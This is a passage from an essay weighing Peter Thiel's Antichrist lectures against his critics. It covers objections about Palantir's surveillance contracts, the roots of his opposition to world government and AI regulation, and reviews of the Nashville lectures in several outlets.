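Lichtenberg calls Thiel a serious thinker who has studied these subjects for a long time, and doesn't conclude that he is lying. His main complaint is that Thiel's theory ends discussion, since nobody can negotiate over the details of an audit or a carbon price with someone who considers the whole project a service to the Antichrist. This objection is better than the one about Thiel's portfolio because it would hold even if he owned nothing, but it is a little too strong. Thiel says that the legionnaires don't know whom they serve,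 so he could in principle still discuss a particular law with them, though he doesn't do so in the published passages about Obama and the pope.

The second common objection is that Thiel sells the surveillance he warns about. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Lectures Met With Protestors* reports that when the San Francisco series opened in 2025, protesters outside suggested he was the Antichrist. It also notes that Palantir was helping the Trump administration with deportations. Talking Points Memo lists contracts with cities, states and the federal government that support surveillance by police and ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

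When Ross Douthat put a version of this to him, Thiel said he obviously didn't think he was doing that. Palantir usually defends itself by saying that its customers own the data, and that its software limits who can see each record and logs who has looked. These controls are useful, but they depend on the customer, because an agency that wants to abuse its files can give its own staff permission to see them.

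A better reply is that Thiel fears a single world government, and equipping the United States doesn't create one and might even prevent it. But Palantir also sells to police forces in Germany, the health service in England, and many other public bodies abroad. Thiel told his San Francisco audience that officials had built the machinery of a future tyranny out of technical agreements, each with a respectable purpose such as catching tax cheats. Software that joins up a government's records to catch terrorists fits that description. If he is right about how tyranny would arrive, he should worry more about his own company than about an encyclical.

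### Older than his AI investments

The best reply to the charge of self-interest is that Thiel disliked powerful states long before the AI boom. Salmagundi published an account by a member of a small reading group that René Girard led at Stanford in the 1990s, which Thiel attended. In RTÉ's *Why is tech bro Peter Thiel talking about the Antichrist?*, Amy Kazmin of the Financial Times traces his world view further back, to his student days at Stanford. Both accounts explain his interest in Girard and the end of the world, but neither mentions regulation.

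His own dated writings are more useful. In 2009 he wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. He hoped people could escape politics on the internet, in outer space, or in new settlements on the ocean. Someone who wants to escape politics has an obvious reason to fear a world government. Hardly anyone was proposing AI rules at the time, so Thiel had little to lose from them.

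Thiel's earlier essay "The Straussian Moment", written for a 2004 conference with Girard and published in 2007, complicates this defence. It discusses Schmitt's fear of a united world with no real politics left, so Thiel's worry about a world state is at least twenty years old. But the essay also recommends Echelon, a secret system through which allied intelligence agencies shared intercepted communications, as a better route to a worldwide American peace than the United Nations. Even then, Thiel disliked international surveillance much less than international bodies that debate in public. He had recently founded Palantir to sell software to intelligence agencies.

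His opinion of people who warn about AI has changed more. He funded Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute when AI was a small industry, and called Yudkowsky a legionnaire of the Antichrist after the industry had become enormous and his firm owned valuable shares in it. If a sudden change at a convenient moment counts against Obama or the pope, it should also count against Thiel. An innocent explanation is that Yudkowsky changed too. Thiel would presumably have hated Yudkowsky's later proposal for a worldwide ban even without owning AI shares. He had also backed DeepMind while he was supporting Yudkowsky, so having money in AI did not stop him from taking its dangers seriously then.

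Thiel's interests don't refute his arguments, just as Obama's political interests don't refute the case for safety tests. But they matter when he asks listeners to trust his judgement, for instance about whether a particular regulator is a step towards tyranny. In Nashville he inferred why Leo and Obama spoke from the fact that they might benefit. By that standard his own motives are more suspect, since he could gain billions of dollars and they could gain some extra popularity. It would be fairer to conclude that none of the three is purely opportunistic, because each has held related views for years.

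### How reviewers judged the Nashville lectures

Reviewers had very different access to the lectures. Motycka, who wrote for the left-leaning Nashville Scene, had the paper's leaked recordings of the first lecture and could check Thiel's words better than most people in the hall. He described the first evening as speculative theology that soon became "one man's theory of everything", and after the last he wrote that Thiel had "never actually delivered his goods".

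Pirate Wires, a right-wing technology site, got better treatment. Talking Points Memo reports that the site's correspondent could bring a notebook after the first day and had the organisers' permission to write about the lectures. The resulting account ran to some 10,000 words. Mike Solana, who founded Pirate Wires, is the chief marketing officer of Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. An account published with that permission and that tie to Thiel can be accurate, but it is unlikely to dwell on his investments.

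Talking Points Memo, a liberal political site, did not attend the lectures and based its essay on the Pirate Wires account. It dismissed the four evenings as "billionaire mumbo jumbo", but noted that Thiel's examples of the global regulatory state include the American Food and Drug Administration as well as the United Nations. The FDA is an odd example because it is a national agency, and its inclusion suggests that Thiel objects to regulation in general as much as to world government.

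Smiley was in the hall and wrote for Baptist News Global, an independent outlet more liberal than most Southern Baptists. She describes a blood-red screen, a mostly white and male audience, and a roped-off section at the front for important guests. She concludes that Thiel accidentally made a case for himself as the Antichrist: he has extreme wealth and influence, he helps the state watch its citizens, and he believes he understands the forces that will save civilisation. The mockery is effective, but like Thiel's theory it is too broad, since her description also fits several other technology billionaires and his fits a great many harmless officials.

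In a review published on the small site Esoteric Media, VisuNews argued that in the third and fourth lectures Thiel moves so quickly between Benedict XVI, religious art and Alexander the Great that the number of references feels like evidence, although each claim fails when a listener asks what supports it. The review is openly contemptuous, but this criticism fits the accusation against Obama and the pope, for which the published passages offer no evidence. The reviewer also thought that Thiel was hedging by refusing to name an Antichrist, a habit that has served him well as an investor. Thiel might call that caution, and it would be strange to fault him both for accusing too many people and for refusing to accuse anyone.

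The most charitable explanation came from the conservative Blaze Media. After attending one lecture, Nelson (2026) suggested in *Peter Thiel has everything. Maybe he just wants to be 19 again* that Thiel may care less about the apocalypse than about recovering the intellectual life he left behind at Stanford. This is a guess about motive, like the others, but someone who misses his student reading group might enjoy spending four evenings on Greek theology at an event that banned recording, whereas a lobbyist would not normally do so.

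Some conservative Protestants strongly disliked the lectures. Mefferd (2026), in *Christian Nationalists Caught Getting ‘Antichrist’ Theology from Transhumanist Venture Capitalist*, attacked well-known figures in the struggle for control of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, for attending. She objected to the Masonic setting and to Thiel himself, a gay libertarian who hopes technology will transform human beings. Her main targets were the pastors, and she asked why they would take their theology from him. Someone could accept all her objections and still agree with Thiel about AI rules.

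Leonardo de Chirico, an Italian evangelical, engaged more with the ideas. In *The Antichrist?* (2026), an Evangelicals Now article about the Rome visit, he wrote that Thiel identifies the Antichrist with a godless globalism and believes that those who control technology can stop it. De Chirico thinks the resulting order would rest on the law of the strongest, and that this is why Thiel resists AI regulation. This is a serious charge to Christians, who are supposed to be suspicious of salvation through power. It is also awkward for Thiel's closing appeal to Nashville as the capital of Protestantism, because de Chirico is a Protestant with no reason to take the pope's side.
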